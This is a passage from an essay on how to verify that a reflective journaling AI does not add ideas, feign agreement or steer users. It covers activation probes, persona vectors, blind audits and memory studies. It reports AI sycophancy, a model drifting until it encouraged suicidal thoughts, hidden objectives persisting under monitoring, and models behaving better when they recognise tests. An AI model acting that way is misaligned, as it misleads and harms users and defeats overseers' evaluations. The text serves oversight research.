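The result, w, is a direction. To score a new reply with activations h, researchers multiply each number in h by the matching number in w and add the products. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If sycophantic replies average (3, 1) and other replies average (1, 2), subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (2, −1). A new reply at (2, 1) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and one at (1, 3) scores −1, so the first reply looks more sycophantic. A tool that scores activations this way is called a probe.

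A good score on new examples shows that the direction w is correlated with the behaviour. To test whether it also affects the behaviour, researchers add a multiple of w to the activations while the model is writing. If the replies become more sycophantic, the direction has some causal role.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used this method to separate sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, the agreement counts as sycophantic if the model answers 6 when nobody offers an opinion. If the user claims 6, agreement is genuine. Praise such as "You are brilliant" counts as sycophantic whatever the answer.

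In a Qwen model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers but nearly at right angles by layer 25. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. In the middle layers, a random example of sycophantic agreement scored higher along its own direction than a random example of anything else more than 97 per cent of the time. Pushing the model along one direction changed the matching behaviour a lot and the others hardly at all, and two smaller models gave similar results. A probe for sycophantic agreement could therefore miss praise, so a developer would need a separate probe for each.

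The steering results suggest that the direction doesn't simply mark false answers, even though sycophantic agreement in these tests always means repeating something false. Pushing the model towards false answers in general should have made it contradict users who were right, but it kept agreeing with them. The method still needs a correct answer, which limits how far it applies to a journal, where a user may be writing about something like whom to invite to a birthday party. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the separation also held in longer conversations without explicit claims, which is some reason to expect it to carry over to journals.

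#### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are directions for a character trait or a role. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated method for finding them. The method starts from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and produces contrasting replies to compare.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did something similar for 275 roles, including "consultant", "jester" and "ghost". They gave each of three models five system prompts per role and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed replies that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the model's usual activations. The resulting direction measures how far the model has moved from its normal assistant character.

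The models often drifted from that character when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a Llama model kept drifting and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along this direction reduced the harm. A model in a reflective role may have many such conversations, so a developer with access to its activations has good reason to watch for this drift. But a model can break the reflective rule without drifting, because an ordinary assistant gives advice. The developer could use the same method to find a direction for strict restatement and measure drift along that instead, although none of these studies tried it.

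A drop in sycophancy after researchers push a model along an internal direction doesn't prove that they have found the source of the sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) pushed two models towards the roles of sceptic, devil's advocate and judge, using vectors that other researchers had made without sycophancy in mind. On average, these vectors reduced sycophancy 68 per cent as much as a purpose-built direction on a Gemma model and 98 per cent as much on a Qwen model, though they were nearly at right angles to that direction. On the Qwen model, random pushes of the same size also reduced sycophancy on average, and the reductions from the three roles exceeded that average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model at all.

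#### Why a signal isn't an intention

People deceive when they try to make someone believe something they think is false. A high score on a sycophancy probe means only that the activations resemble those recorded during replies that researchers labelled sycophantic. A learned habit of echoing confident users could produce the same resemblance without any aim to influence what the user believes. Vennemeyer and colleagues showed that their models could answer correctly when asked neutrally, which rules out simple ignorance. They still call the relation between sycophantic agreement and deception an open question.

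A user who wants only reflection doesn't need the answer, since simulated agreement and steering break the rule with or without an intention.

### Hidden aims and recognised tests

Intention matters more if someone has deliberately trained a model to pursue an aim hidden from its users. For instance, a company that sells both a journal app and counselling might train the app to dwell on whatever sounds like distress. Researchers study such cases with blind audits, in which one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and another tries to find out what it is. Young cites work by Marks and colleagues as evidence that hidden objectives can persist even under careful monitoring.

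A developer can use the same design to test auditors. One team makes a copy of the reflective model that favours hopeful statements, but only when the user writes about her marriage and only after thirty turns. The auditors receive this copy and an unaltered one, without knowing which is which. If they can't tell the two apart, their approval of the real product is weak evidence that it has no slant of that kind. If they can, this mainly shows that they can detect slants like the one the team planted.

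A model may also behave better when its input looks like a test. Blandfort and Pawar found that several of the newest models they tested hardly ever misbehaved in tool-use tasks. They caution that their controls can't detect whether a model recognised the test, so these low rates might not reflect how it behaves elsewhere. The balanced pairs in the swap test, such as "Work has gone badly this week. Things at home have gone well", are easy to recognise as test material because few people write like that.

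Real messages from users who agree to share them make better test material than artificial ones, and the developer can compare the violation rates on the two. Suppose a judge finds nine violations in 300 replies to real messages and none in 300 replies to artificial ones. If the true rates were equal and the violations independent, the chance that all nine would fall among the real messages would be (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2 per cent. The model may have recognised the artificial messages as tests, or the real messages may be harder to restate. To separate these explanations, the developer can send the same real messages twice, once as the users typed them and once with a heading such as "Evaluation item 14 of 300". A lower violation rate with the heading would suggest that signs of a test affect the model's behaviour. If the rates are the same, the model may behave the same way whether or not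 it detects a test, or it may have recognised both sets as tests.

### What users remember and notice

If a user writes "I'm drowning at work" and the model replies "You're overwhelmed at work", only she can say whether that is what she meant. She is also the best source on whether the reply felt like agreement. Her answers are most useful straight after the reply, but even then she may accept a word because it sounds right, as the man in Rogers's group accepted "disappointed".

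A user is a much less reliable source on where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to propose solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person produced 40 short ideas, half of them copied from a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence about each, with the chatbot's help half the time. About a week later, the researchers showed them these sentences, mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones, and asked where each idea and its wording had come from.

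| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |

When people had written up the chatbot's idea in their own words, they usually claimed the idea as their own, so they identified its source less accurately than chance. Their average confidence in these cases was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves. A statistical model of their answers suggests that people who had forgotten an idea's source tended to guess that it was theirs.

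A slip by a reflective model can easily lead to this situation. The model suggests an evening for a talk, and the teacher then writes a paragraph in her own words about how the evening might go. She could also make the opposite mistake and credit the model with her own idea when it only paraphrased her. In a similar condition, where the participant had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, people wrongly credited the chatbot 36 per cent of the time. A user who complains that the model gave her an idea may therefore be wrong too.

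The experiment doesn't show how often either mistake would happen with a real journal. Participants worked through 40 ideas about impersonal subjects in one session, and people may better remember the origin of a personal idea, such as leaving a job. If the same percentages applied, a user's statement that "the ideas were all mine" would be of little use. Suppose 5 in 100 ideas in a journal came from the model and the user wrote all of them up herself. About 3.4 in 100 of the ideas she later claimed as hers would still have come from the model.

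#### Influence that writers don't notice

People can also miss an influence while it is happening. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant affected both the opinions they expressed in the post and their answers in a survey afterwards.

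For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions with an AI assistant and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever a writer paused, typically after two seconds. Many writers had not finished working out what they thought by then, and instead judged the suggestion and built on it. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers didn't notice the influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

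These assistants offered new opinions, which a reflective model must not do, so the experiments don't show that restatement changes people's views. But they suggest a simple precaution, having the app wait to reply until the user says she has finished, and they show that people's feeling of control is poor evidence that they weren't influenced.

People sometimes accept a distortion they know about. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs more opinionated, competent and positive. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. Heavy users in the essay trial by Abdulhai and colleagues were also satisfied with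 essays that sounded less like them. So a user who approves of a restatement may just like how it makes her sound.

### Writing it down first

A dated record lets the user check where an idea came from without relying on memory. Before she opens the chat, she writes a few lines about what is on her mind, and the app timestamps them and prevents later changes. It does the same with each of her messages before the model replies, and with each reply. She can then search the record for the idea's first appearance.

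Suppose the teacher's notes on Monday say that she is tired, is thinking of leaving the school and hasn't told her husband. The model replies by suggesting that she set aside an evening to talk to him. On Thursday she writes, "I'm going to tell him on Friday evening." A month later she may remember the plan as entirely hers, but the record shows that the idea of an evening first appeared in the model's reply. If Monday's notes had already mentioned Friday evening, they would show that she had the idea before the model suggested it.

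The conversation record can't settle every case. If the plan first appears in her own message after a reply that only repeated "You haven't told your husband", the model didn't supply the idea, but its choice of sentence may have prompted it. The record also can't include ideas she had but never wrote down, or ones she picked up from a friend or another chatbot. Zindulka and colleagues recommend revision histories and saved snapshots for tracing where ideas came from, but they tested people's memory without these aids, so their study doesn't show how much they help.

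The notes can also help detect steering, provided the user writes them before each session. If her husband takes up a tenth of her notes in the first week and half of them by the third month, the cause could be the app's replies or a change in her marriage. To distinguish the two, the app could, with her consent, save her entry without replying on randomly chosen evenings. If her next-day notes mention her husband more often after evenings with a reply than after evenings without one, the replies are probably responsible. A single user would need many evenings, and effects that last longer than a day would blur the comparison, so a developer would get a clearer answer from many users.

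The table sets each kind of evidence against the three demands, with tests on the replies included for comparison.

| Evidence | Adds no content | Doesn't feign agreement | Doesn't steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the replies | Strong, if the judge compares each claim with the user's messages | Strong for stated agreement, using the three-user test, but not for agreement that users read into silence | Good for single replies, using the swap test; long conversations are harder |
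| The model's own statement | Weak; another model can check the same transcript | Very weak, because it depends on what the model would have told someone else | Very weak, for the same reason |
| Visible reasoning | An admission helps; finding nothing means little | An admission is strong evidence; finding nothing is modest reassurance | Probably little, since selection may need no written reasoning |
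| Internal measurements | No tested probe among these studies | Promising where there is a right answer; needs access to the model's activations | No tested probe among these studies |
| The user's impression | Good on whether a paraphrase fits her meaning, poor on where an idea came from | Shows whether she heard agreement, not whether it followed her opinion | Poor, because people can miss the influence |
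| A dated record | Strong on who wrote an idea down first | Little, unless combined with other tests | Shows a change of subject; needs random evenings without replies to show the cause |
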